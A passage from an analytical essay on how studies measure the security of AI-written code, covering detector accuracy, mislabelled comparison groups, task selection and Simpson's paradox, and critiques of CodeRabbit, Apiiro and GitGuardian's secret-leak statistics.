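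The accuracy of a classifier that detects AI-written code can be misleading when such code is rare. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, cites a detector that told ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 93% of the time for both groups and 5.9% of commits come from agents, as in Horikawa and colleagues' test data. Out of 10,000 commits, the detector would correctly flag 549 of the 590 from agents, but it would also flag 659 of the 9,410 from humans. More than half of the flagged commits would be human-written.

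To test detection on real commits, Horikawa and colleagues collected commits signed by any of five agents, along with unsigned commits from the same projects, and removed the signatures. They trained detectors on some projects and tested them on others, using about 2.7 million commits in all. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the results for a detector based on word frequencies, which was the best in the full test.

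| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All agents, message and code | 0.859 |
| All agents, message only | 0.859 |
| All agents, code only | 0.716 |
| Claude Code, message and code | 0.860 |
| Claude Code, against human commits of similar size | 0.600 |
| Claude Code, against human commits of similar size, code only | 0.533 |
| Claude Code, when absent from the training data | 0.524 |

Giving the detector the code as well as the commit message did not improve its results. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When the researchers compared commits with similar message lengths and numbers of changed lines, a detector using only the code did barely better than chance. This is a problem for security studies, which depend on correct labels of who wrote the code. A detector that relies on message length would also label the commits of careful developers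 who write long messages as AI-written, and those developers may well write safer code.

Despite an AUC of 0.859, the detector found only half of the agent commits at its chosen threshold, and only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents. In 10,000 commits with 590 from agents, it would flag about 880, of which about 290 would be from agents. The detector may be more accurate than these figures suggest, because some of the flagged "human" commits may be unsigned agent work. However, the researchers tested it on agent commits whose signatures they had removed. The results may not apply to commits whose authors never disclosed the AI, because developers who hide their use of AI may also edit the code or the message.

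A stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, didn't solve the problem of detecting AI-written code. After seeing 16 labelled examples, it reached an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits, close to the result of a much simpler detector.

The detectors also failed on agents that were not in their training data. A detector based on message length, change size and other numerical features did better when Claude Code was left out of training, with an AUC of 0.702. But at the threshold chosen on the other agents, it found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also varied over time. For a detector trained in June 2025 and never updated, the AUC on Copilot commits fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August. During the dip, fewer Copilot commits contained a standard "Initial plan" line and other template text. Anyone who used such a detector to measure Copilot's popularity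 could have mistaken the change in the detector's performance for a fall and recovery in Copilot use.

Ghaleb reports a score of 97.2%, well above these results, but for an easier task. He trained a classifier to identify which of five agents had submitted a pull request, using 33,580 pull requests from those agents and none from humans. The classifier would attribute a human's pull request to one of the five agents, so the 97.2% doesn't measure how well it can tell an agent from a person.

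The figure is an F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's labels that were correct with the share of each agent's pull requests that it found. The score is weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65% of them. The unweighted average of the five agents' scores is about 89%. The classifier found only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code, the smallest group, and attributed most of the others to Devin. As in the study of commits, the text around the code helped identify the agent more than the code did. The most useful single feature was how often the commit messages ran to several lines.

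### What mislabelled code does to a comparison

Because every method misses some AI-written code, a group labelled "human" usually means "no sign of AI". Suppose 6% of AI-written changes and 3% of human ones contain a flaw, so the true ratio is 2. If 40% of the "human" group is unlabelled AI-written code, that group's flaw rate is:

0.60 × 3% + 0.40 × 6% = 4.2%

The ratio falls to 6 / 4.2 = 1.43. More generally, if R is the true ratio and c is the share of the "human" group that is really AI-written, then

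observed ratio = R / (1 − c + cR)

With c at 40%, the observed ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.40 = 2.5, however insecure the AI-written code is. If AI-written code is safer than human-written code, the same mixing also moves the ratio towards 1, making the AI-written code look less safe than it is.

Labelling errors in the AI group move the ratio further in the same direction. If a person wrote one in seven of the changes labelled as AI-written, the AI group's rate would be 5.57% and the ratio would be 1.33.

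The 40% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real share. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labelled as human, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of them. The check would have missed any agent-written pull request without such signs.

We can conclude that published ratios are always too close to 1 only if labelled and unlabelled AI-written code have the same flaw rate. But the AI-written code that developers rework most carefully may be the most likely to lose its label. The table gives invented figures for 5,000 changes in which developers reworked the labelled AI-written code less carefully than the unlabelled AI-written code.

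| Who wrote the change | Changes | Flawed | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, labelled | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| AI, unlabelled | 1,800 | 36 | 2% |
| Human | 2,700 | 81 | 3% |

A researcher who can see only the labels compares 6% with the 2.6% rate for the other 4,500 changes (117 flawed) and reports a ratio of 2.3. But 2.9% of all AI-written changes (66 of 2,300) are flawed, which is slightly lower than the rate for human code. The "human" group is again 40% AI-written, but this time the ratio is much too high. If developers labelled their most careful AI work and hid the rest, the ratio would be too low.

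Some evidence suggests that labelled code is unusual. In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits that credited an AI tool, either in a trailer or in the developer's own words. They counted a function as vulnerable if at least two of three pattern-based tools flagged it, and 7.2% of the functions met that criterion. But one project, Serial Studio, supplied 6,159 of the functions, and only 3.4% of those were vulnerable. Without that project, the rate rises to 8.7%. In the second-largest project, a programming language called Nature, the rate was 20%. The average therefore depends heavily on which projects credit their AI tools.

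The type of trace also affects which work a study includes. Devin appears in both pull requests and signed commits. Khosravani and Mockus sorted its work by type and found that new features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but only 21% of its commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. If those kinds of work differ in risk, the same agent could seem safer or less safe depending on which trace researchers use.

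### Tracing a published vulnerability back to an AI tool

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* works in the opposite direction, starting from published vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists its sources, and AppSec Labs' *ai wrote the code the cve is still yours* outlines the tracing. The process is roughly as follows:

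1. The radar collects advisories from public databases, including the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's own.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
3. It uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to trace the repaired code back to the commit that introduced the flaw.
4. It searches that earlier commit for more than 15 signs of AI tools, such as bot email addresses, typical messages and co-author trailers.

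The project's page names GPT-5.4 as the verifier of its most recent cases.

The radar can lose cases at each step. By 24 March 2026 it had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of them, about 11,200, had a fix. If the flaw was a missing check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves no faulty line to trace back. If someone has since reformatted the faulty line, `git blame` may point to that harmless change. The radar also misses AI-written code when the original commit carries no sign of the AI tool.

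According to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, by 20 March 2026 the radar had linked 74 cases, out of 43,849 advisories, to AI tools. Four days later the project's page listed 78.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the radar, told The Register that the count of 74 is a lower bound, so dividing it by 43,849 (0.17%) does not give the share of vulnerabilities that AI tools caused. The researchers found no sign of AI in the other cases, but AI may still have written some of that code. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written. The researchers could confirm only about 20 of its cases because most of the traces of AI were gone. From projects like that, Zhao estimated that the real number was 5 to 10 times the confirmed count, or roughly 370 to 740 cases. That estimate assumes that traces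 disappear from other projects at a similar rate.

Zhao also warned against treating the low count as good news, saying it "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality." Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so AI-written code would have to be far safer than human code for AI tools to have caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities. The blind spots are real, but the comparison is flawed because the 4% figure describes recent commits, while many advisories concern code that people wrote years ago. Even with perfect labels, new AI-written code would account for a small share of today's vulnerabilities, because researchers have had less time to find its flaws.

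Infosecurity Magazine reports 6 published flaws traced to AI-written code for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. This count depends on how much AI-written code there is, how often it contains a flaw, what share of those flaws someone finds and publishes, and what share of the published flaws still carry a recognisable trace of AI. If the flaw rate stayed the same and each of the other three factors grew by 80%, the count would rise by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 5.8, enough to go from 6 to 35.

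All three probably grew somewhat. The Register reports that Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March and links this to the tool's surge in popularity. Claude Code also signs many of its commits, while Cursor and GitHub Copilot's autocomplete often leave no signature that the radar can detect. The breakdown by tool therefore doesn't show which one writes the least secure code. The radar's makers can also raise the count by adding more signatures to its detection rules.

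People are also publishing far more vulnerabilities of every kind. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 GitHub-reviewed advisories published between January and 23 September 2026, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years. Even without the 629 advisories for OpenClaw, the most of any project, the 2026 total would be more than twice that of any of those years. The number of AI-linked cases would therefore probably have grown even if AI tools had caused a constant share of all vulnerabilities.

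## Do AI-labelled changes differ from other changes in more than their author?

Even if every label were correct, comparing labelled and unlabelled changes would not isolate the effect of AI. Developers choose which work to give an AI tool and how much of its output to keep. Reviewers decide what to merge, and researchers decide which projects to study. Each choice can make the AI-written code in a sample look safer or less safe than it would if AI and people had done the same work under the same conditions.

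### From the task to the sample

AI coding agents receive tasks in different ways. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents from the AIDev collection. Maintainers assign reported issues to GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin takes requests through Slack or a web page, and developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves. The researchers classed 3.85% of the pull requests as security work after checking candidates by hand. The share was 1.3% for Codex and 14.6% for Claude Code, so a raw comparison of flaws in the two agents' changes would partly compare different kinds of work.

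Agents and people also get different tasks. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents did relatively more documentation and testing, while people did more work on build systems and chores. Developers often give agents well-defined tasks such as updating documentation, which may be why projects merge some agents' work faster, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). A documentation change has almost no chance of adding an injection flaw, so this division of work makes AI-written changes look safer. Giving agents whole new features, with new inputs and permission checks, makes their changes look less safe.

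Developers accepted only about 22% to 30% of AI tools' suggestions in studies cited by *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). If developers reject the insecure suggestions, the code that reaches a project is safer than the model's raw output. But they mostly reject suggestions because the code doesn't do what they need, and an insecure function can still do its job.

Review is the next filter, but Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found little sign that merged changes were safer than rejected ones. They ran Semgrep on projects before and after 675 security-related pull requests by agents. Summed across the five agents, their results show that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) introduced at least one finding, compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13.2%). However, 15 rejected Copilot pull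 requests contained at least 421 of the study's 853 findings, so a sample of merged changes would have far fewer findings per pull request but about the same share of pull requests with a finding.

The amount of review also varies. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in projects with both kinds of pull request, 25% of the reviewed human pull requests had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of the reviewed agent ones. Maintainers may also read a change without commenting. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible revision after feedback and no commits by a reviewer in 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests. Reviewers had shaped 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only 1 of Codex's 167. If human review removes flaws, AI-written code that gets less of it will look worse once merged than it would have after equal review.

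Finally, researchers often keep only popular projects, measured by GitHub stars. Liu and colleagues found 587,118 repositories that might contain AI-written commits, of which 12,770 (2.2%) had at least 100 stars. This threshold removes many abandoned experiments, but also most applications whose code someone generated and never read. If those applications are less secure than AI-written code in established projects, the filter makes AI-written code look more secure than it is overall. The filter also removes beginners' hand-written projects, so it could make AI-written code look either more or less secure relative to human-written code.

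A few very active projects can still dominate what remains. In the data used by Siddiq and colleagues, 22 of the 2,807 repositories accounted for half of all the agents' pull requests. The repository for Mochi, a programming language, had 8,913, more than a quarter of the total, while the median repository had two.

### Worse on every task and better overall

The choice of tasks alone can reverse a result. In this invented example, AI-labelled changes have a higher flaw rate than other changes for every kind of work:

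| Kind of change | AI-labelled: flawed / all | Rate | Other: flawed / all | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and documentation | 7 / 700 | 1% | 1 / 200 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary features | 15 / 250 | 6% | 16 / 400 | 4% |
| Login and payments | 10 / 50 | 20% | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| All | 32 / 1,000 | 3.2% | 77 / 1,000 | 7.7% |

Overall, the AI-labelled changes have less than half the flaw rate of the others, because 70% of them are tests and documentation. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

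A researcher who knows the kind of each change can correct for differences in the mix of work by applying both groups' flaw rates to the same mix. With the mix of all 2,000 changes (900, 650 and 450), the AI rates would produce 138 flawed changes and the other rates 98, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 0.42. The ratio depends slightly on the mix chosen. It is 1.5 with the AI group's own mix and just under 1.4 with the other group's.

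Merge rates show a similar effect in real data. Siddiq and colleagues report that projects merged 695 of the 1,130 closed agent pull requests related to security, or 61.5%. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports a merge rate of 76.8% for all closed agent pull requests in AIDev, which implies about 77% for those unrelated to security. Most of this gap of 16 percentage points arises because Codex submitted many pull requests, which projects usually merged, but only a small share of them concerned security. Within each agent's pull requests, the gap was 15 points for Claude Code, 6 for Copilot and 4 for Devin, and it was slightly reversed for Codex and Cursor. The average gap, weighted by each agent's number of security pull requests, is only about 4 points.

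Comparing changes only within the same project can reverse the difference between agents and people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that tell automated tools how to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents that did not disclose themselves and 78.9% of those from people, a difference of 8.5 percentage points in the agents' favour. Adjusting for size, tool and month reduced the difference to 6.2 points. Also comparing pull requests only within the same repository put the agents 4.0 points behind. The undisclosed agents evidently did much of their work in projects that merge nearly everything. These figures measure merging rather than security, but a difference in flaw rates could also reverse if agents work mostly in projects with unusually strict or lax security.

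### AI code in the thousand most popular projects

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked directly at where AI-written code ends up. They examined every file changed in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories between January 2022 and mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. They report in the abstract that AI-written code is concentrated in tests, documentation, refactoring and boilerplate, while people still write most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. If so, AI gets the safer work, as in the invented table.

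The detailed results support only part of the abstract's claim. The researchers labelled 38.6% of documentation files as AI-written, 34.5% of core logic, 22.3% of tests and 9.7% of configuration and data files. The share labelled as AI-written was therefore lower for tests than for core logic, contrary to the abstract.

The labels come from a detector that combines five existing AI-text detectors. On a test set that was half human-written and half AI-written, it classified 71.8% of files correctly and found 72.2% of the AI-written ones, so it must also have flagged about 29% of the human-written ones. At that rate, it would report 29% AI-written code in a project that contained none. Yet the reported shares for tests, configuration files, Java (25.4%) and C (27.3%) are all below 29%, so the error rate must differ between kinds of files. The apparent preference for documentation over configuration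 could therefore come partly from the detector.

The human files in the test set were written between 2008 and 2010, so the detector's error rate on modern human code is unknown. It may be high, since the researchers put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November.

These errors make the security results hard to interpret. The detector attributed more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people and less than 25% to AI. A detector that wrongly flags that much human code could produce such a share even if AI had written none of the vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues also subtract AI's share of vulnerability fixes from its share of vulnerabilities introduced. The difference is positive in every language, from 0.4 percentage points in Rust to 7.6 in C#, so AI accounted for a larger share of the introductions than of the fixes. But the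 paper describes this both as a negative contribution to security and as "relatively positive", and its section on trends puts AI's share of fixes 3 to 5 points above its share of introductions throughout 2022.

The median severity score was 7.0 for AI-labelled vulnerabilities and 7.1 for human ones. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI-labelled vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. Wang and colleagues take this difference as a feature of AI-written code, but it may reflect the kind of software instead. The detector flagged TypeScript and C# files most often, and both languages are common in web applications, where flaws are usually reachable over a network whoever wrote them.

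Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several of their core findings depend on the detector. They chose not to analyse its errors in depth and left measuring the effect of those errors on the results to future work.

### Five agents against one human baseline

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used AIDev's labels instead of a detector and tried to make the human group comparable. The study covers the same 33,596 agent pull requests and 4,027 human ones. The human pull requests come only from the 810 repositories where agents were also active, and from the same months, December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan also capped the number from each repository so that no one project would dominate the human group.

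The security check searched the added lines for text patterns associated with eight weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It covered the 8,933 pull requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Agents appeared to do better than people, with findings in 2.9% of their pull requests compared with 4.6% of the human ones, a ratio of 0.63. This was partly because the agents' code contained fewer hard-coded credentials.

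The groups are only loosely matched. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 shared repositories, but the main results also include agent pull requests from other repositories. For example, the comparison of reverts (merged changes that a project later undid) uses 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone. The security results also seem to include all the analysed agent pull requests, judging by the width of the confidence interval. The paper doesn't describe a limit on how many agent pull requests could come from one repository. Mochi's 8,913 pull requests probably came mostly from Codex, since no other agent opened more than 4,970 in total.

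Pooling the agents hides large differences between them. Kraishan found at least one pattern in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of Codex's and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Codex supplied 59% of the analysed agent pull requests, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Codex. Giving each of the five agents equal weight would raise the pooled figure from 2.9% to roughly 4%, close to the 4.6% for human pull requests.

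The agents also did different work, as the table shows. The security shares are from Siddiq and colleagues and the other figures from Kraishan.

| | Median lines changed | Security-related work | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 76 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 14.6% | 10.5% |
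| People | 52 | not comparable | 11.5% |

Claude Code's typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's, so a pattern search had far more chances to match something in it. Kraishan calls size "the confound to watch" and also compared findings per line, but used a statistic that hardly corrects for size. The statistic is the chance that a random agent pull request has more findings per line than a random human one, minus the chance that it has fewer. More than nine in ten pull requests have no findings, so their rate is zero whatever their length. The statistic therefore nearly equals the share of agent pull requests with any finding minus the share of human ones. For Claude Code that difference is 9.5% − 4.6% = 4.9 points, and the published statistic is 0.05. For Cursor, the figures are −3.0 points and −0.03.

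A better check in the paper sorts pull requests into five groups by size. The agents had an advantage in the group with the largest pull requests, and there was no difference in the other four. This makes a general advantage for agents doubtful, but it doesn't support the claim that their code is less secure.

Kraishan suggests that the agents' good results may arise because agents write cautious, template-like code or because people give them small, well-specified tasks, but says that the study cannot separate these explanations. Kraishan also notes that tasks were not randomly assigned, that a text-pattern match does not confirm a vulnerability, and that the results may not apply to private projects or later versions of the agents.

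### What labelled commits add to a project

Liu and colleagues instead studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories that carried explicit signs of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They ran static analysers on each changed file before and after the commit and counted a finding as introduced only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed. They left out tests, documentation and configuration files, so harmless changes to those files could not make the AI tools look safer.

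The commits introduced 484,366 findings, of which 89.3% were maintainability problems such as unused variables. Only 22,687 (4.7%) concerned security, and they came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the total. One rule, which warns about file paths that a program builds from variable parts, produced 38% of the security findings.

Liu and colleagues did not include a human comparison group, explaining that developers may use AI without leaving a trace and that an unreliable baseline could bias the results. This is a sound reason, but without a comparison group, readers cannot tell from the study whether 1.7% is high or low.

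The study found that AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security findings as they fixed. People who add new features also tend to add more warnings than they remove, because the project grows. Without the same ratio for human commits, the 1.5 mainly shows that security findings were accumulating.

Security findings per commit ranged from 0.043 for Devin to 0.103 for Claude. Liu and colleagues say these differences may come from how people use the tools. They also checked 99 findings by hand and judged 85.9% to be real issues. Since only about one finding in twenty concerned security, a random sample of that size would contain around five security findings, too few to estimate the false-positive rate for security findings.

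### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

Unlike Liu and colleagues, CodeRabbit used a human comparison group. Its report compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not, though the company says it cannot guarantee that people alone wrote the second group. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request and the human group 6.45, hence the ratio of 1.7.

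Most of those issues are unrelated to security. CodeRabbit used its own categories, which include naming, formatting and readability, and readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group. *The AI code quality gap, in numbers*, an article by the organisers of the Black Hat MEA security conference, gives 94 security findings per 100 AI pull requests and 60 per 100 human ones, a ratio of 1.57. Security therefore made up about 9% of all issues in each group.

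The better-known figure of 2.74 is only for cross-site scripting, as Patel (2025) reports in *The 2.74× Problem*, although the article's headline applies it to security flaws in general. CodeRabbit's press release gives a rise of 1.5 to 2 times for security as a whole.

Improper password handling, such as weak hashing, accounts for most of the security gap, with 66 findings per 100 AI pull requests and 35 per 100 human ones. If each finding belongs to only one category, all other security findings total 28 per 100 in the AI group and 25 in the human group, a ratio of 1.1. Cross-site scripting would then account for at most 28 findings per 100 AI pull requests and, given its ratio of 2.74, at most about 10 per 100 human ones. That ratio would therefore be based on no more than 15 findings in the human pull requests, and probably fewer.

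The size of the AI group is also unclear. Black Hat MEA gives three of the group's rates to two decimal places: 65.99, 70.37 and 194.28 findings per 100 pull requests. None of these is possible with 320 pull requests. For the first, 211 findings would give 65.94 and 212 would give 66.25. All three rates fit a group of 297 (196, 209 and 577 findings). Perhaps 23 pull requests were dropped before the calculation, in which case the reason matters.

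CodeRabbit's statistics probably overstate the certainty of its results. It calculated the ratios with a Poisson model, which usually assumes that issues occur independently and at a constant rate within each group. Given the published averages, such a model predicts that about 95% of AI pull requests would have at most 16 issues and about 95% of human ones at most 11. The actual 95th percentiles were 39.2 and 22.65, so issues were heavily concentrated in some pull requests. For the security ratio of 1.57, the Poisson model gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.0. If the concentration made the true variance four times as large as the model assumes, the interval would be about 1.0 to 2.5.

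CodeRabbit doesn't mention matching pull requests by project, task or size in its public summary, and the full methodology is in a report behind a sign-up form. Size alone could account for the difference in issue counts, since the two groups would have the same number of issues per line if the AI pull requests were on average 1.7 times as long.

### Apiiro's tenfold rise

Apiiro analysed code from tens of thousands of repositories and several thousand developers in Fortune 50 companies. It reports that developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as their colleagues and that AI-assisted teams had ten times as many security findings. Taken together, these figures imply a much smaller rise per commit:

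- With four times the commits: 10 / 4 = 2.5 times the findings per commit.
- With three times the commits: 10 / 3 ≈ 3.3 times the findings per commit.

Even that rate is uncertain, because Apiiro also uses "10×" for the growth in monthly findings from December 2024 to June 2025. If the figure comes from that growth, dividing it by three or four mixes a change over time with a difference between two groups of developers, and the result has no clear meaning. The answer also depends on the unit. Apiiro says the number of pull requests fell by nearly a third while each became larger, so findings per pull request would have risen about fifteenfold.

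The findings could have grown over time without any change in the security of AI-written code. If three times as many developers used AI assistants in June as in December, and each produced 3.3 times as much code with them, the findings would grow tenfold even if the number per line stayed the same. Apiiro does not report how much AI-generated code there was in either month, whether it used the same repositories and scanning rules throughout, or whether the teams that adopted AI were working on newer or riskier products.

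The breakdown by category is also hard to reconcile with the tenfold rise in total findings. Privilege escalation paths, which let a user gain rights they should not have, rose by 322%, to 4.2 times their earlier level. Design flaws rose to 2.5 times their earlier level, and developers with AI assistants exposed certain cloud keys nearly twice as often. Syntax errors and logic bugs fell. None of these categories grew that much, so either the growth came mainly from other kinds of finding or the percentages measure something other than total counts. The first explanation is possible because Apiiro also counts flaws in outside packages and cloud settings as findings.

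The two companies also report opposite results for logic errors. Apiiro reports that logic bugs in AI-written code fell by more than 60%, while CodeRabbit found 75% more logic and correctness issues in AI pull requests. Both results may be correct for their own samples, which differ in projects, tools and definitions. Apiiro sells a product for managing the risks it describes, and its article lists no limitations.

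### What matching can repair

Matching means comparing each AI-labelled change with a human change that is similar in other respects. Matching by project accounts for differences in programming language, security rules and how readily maintainers merge. The infrastructure study shows how much these differences can matter. But within a project, people may still give AI the documentation and write the login system themselves. Matching by project also leaves out projects that have only one kind of change, including applications written entirely by AI, so the result applies only to projects with both kinds.

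Matching changes by task deals with that division of work between AI and people if the task categories are narrow enough. A "new feature" can be a coloured button or a password reset, and the chances of introducing a security flaw may be very different. Records such as pull request titles seldom show how urgent or difficult the work was.

Size needs more care because it partly depends on who wrote the code. Suppose a person solves a task in 50 lines and an AI tool solves the same task in 200. Matching by size would pair the AI's solution with a 200-line human change, which probably does a bigger job. This would hide any harm caused by the AI's extra code. But if people give AI larger tasks, ignoring size could make the AI look responsible for harm that comes from the size of the task. A researcher who knows the task can match by task and treat length as part of the result, but one who has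 only the finished code cannot tell whether the AI wrote more code than a person would have or was given a larger task.

Matching only merged changes has a similar weakness, because reviewers may already have treated AI-written and human changes differently. Matching on the code alone also doesn't account for who submitted it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 human and agent pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter had the most influence on merging in both groups.

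## Do AI-assisted commits leak more secrets?

Leaked secrets should be easier to compare than security flaws, because nobody has to show that a working password is exploitable. In the best-known figures, GitGuardian reports a 2025 leak rate of 3.2% for commits that Claude Code co-authored and 1.5% for all public GitHub commits. The meaning of those percentages depends on which strings GitGuardian counts as secrets and what it divides their number by.

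### How a scanner recognises a secret

Some secrets have a known format. For example, Amazon cloud access keys often begin with `AKIA`, and some GitHub tokens begin with `ghp_`. A scanner can search for the prefix followed by the right number of characters. Some formats also include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the others, which lets the scanner reject strings that only look similar.

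Passwords have no fixed format, and GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes them as notoriously difficult to detect with conventional methods. One clue is randomness, which a scanner can measure as entropy:

entropy per character = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. The word "password" scores 2.75 bits, and a 16-character string with no repeated characters scores 4. But harmless strings such as file fingerprints are just as random as keys, and many real passwords are ordinary words. Scanners therefore also use context, such as whether the program assigns the string to a variable called `password`.

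In a live check, the scanner sends the credential to its service and records whether the service accepts it. This gives the clearest result, but it works only for services the scanner is built to contact. A key can also fail the check because its owner cancelled it after the leak.

Placeholders and test keys are a problem for all these methods:

```python
API_KEY = "your-api-key-here"       # placeholder: opens nothing
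API_KEY = "test-0000000000000000"   # test key: probably opens nothing
API_KEY = os.environ["API_KEY"]     # reads the key from outside the code
PASSWORD = "harbour-lamp-42"        # real, or an example?
```

People can't always tell whether a possible credential is real. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a test collection that labels possible credentials as true, false or unknown.

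Secret scanners differ widely in accuracy. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that 75% of the alerts from GitHub's scanner were real secrets, but the scanner found only 6% of the secrets in the test set. For five of the nine tools, fewer than 7% of alerts were real secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on web applications containing 194 known credentials. One scanner, Titus, was right in 78.4% of its alerts but found only 20.6% of the credentials. Another, SecretFinder, raised 1,402 false alarms.

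How a program arranges its credentials also affects how many a scanner finds. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports that the scanner TruffleHog detected 67% of credentials when each was alone in a file and 100% when several shared a file. It missed Amazon keys unless the matching secret key was also there. If AI tools tend to put all of a project's keys in one settings file and people spread them out, such a scanner would find more secrets in the AI-written code even if the human-written code contained just as many.

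### What GitGuardian counted

GitGuardian classes a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool's account made it, or if a person made it and a co-author trailer contains the tool's email address. The 3.2% leak rate is for commits with Claude Code's trailer, while the 1.5% rate is for all public commits, including AI-assisted ones. Claude Code's labelled commits were only 0.4% of the total, so excluding them would hardly change the baseline. However, the baseline also contains an unknown amount of unlabelled AI-written code.

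GitGuardian counts every match for keys with distinctive formats, but for kinds of secrets that often cause false alarms, it counts a secret only if the first occurrence was valid. A machine-learning filter also removes strings that look like secrets but are harmless in context, including some test and dummy credentials. According to GitGuardian's internal evaluations, the filter has a precision of about 99% or more. The company applied it to data back to 2021 so that the yearly totals would be comparable.

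That is a careful way to measure a trend over time. Comparing AI-assisted commits with others also requires the filter to work equally well on both, and it may not if, for example, models write placeholders in a different style from people. GitGuardian gives only one precision figure, rather than one for each group.

GitGuardian also excludes repositories with extreme leak rates, for example where a program appears to have generated the commits. This stops a few projects from dominating the result, but it could remove more AI-assisted commits than human ones. The report gives neither the cut-off nor the number of repositories removed.

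The report describes the 1.5% as the share of commits "containing an exposed credential". But it also gives the totals for 2025, and dividing one by the other gives the same figure:

28.65 million secrets / 1.94 billion commits = 0.0148, or 1.5%

The 1.5% therefore appears to be the number of secrets per 100 commits. For it to also be the share of commits that leak secrets, almost every leaking commit would have to contain exactly one, which is unlikely because a single settings file often holds several. The 3.2% appears to use the same unit, because Claude Code's commits were 0.4% of all commits and contained 0.9% of the secrets, and 0.9 / 0.4 × 1.48% is about 3.3%.

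Counting leaked secrets and counting the commits that leak them can give opposite results. Suppose 10 of 1,000 AI-assisted commits each leak three secrets, while 12 of 1,000 human commits each leak one. The AI-assisted commits leak 2.5 times as many secrets in total but are less likely to leak any.

### A yearly average above the highest month

The report also compares Claude Code's commits with human-only commits by month. The Claude Code rate rose from near zero in January to a peak in August, then fell steadily until December.

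| 2025 | Claude Code, secrets per 1,000 commits | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 32 | 15 (all public commits) | 2.1 |
| August | 31 | about 13 (human-only commits) | 2.4 |
| December | 13 | about 13 (human-only commits) | 1.0 |

These figures cannot all use the same counting method, because an average over the year cannot be higher than the highest month. The mismatch is too large for rounding to explain. Claude Code's 0.4% of public commits is about 7.8 million, and 2.16 million of those came in December, when the rate was 13. Even if every other month had matched August's peak, the yearly average would have been:

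(2.16 × 13 + 5.6 × 31) / 7.76 ≈ 26 secrets per 1,000 commits

The report does not explain the difference. The yearly figure may count every copy of a secret, while the monthly series counts each secret once. Counting copies can greatly increase the total. In data from 6,943 malware-infected computers, GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences of secrets but only 33,185 different ones. The monthly series may also use a different filter or a different set of repositories.

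If the monthly series is correct and the human rate stayed near 13, Claude Code's leak rate for the year was at most twice the human rate. It was probably lower, since the tool's use grew most in the second half of the year and its leak rate was falling by the autumn.

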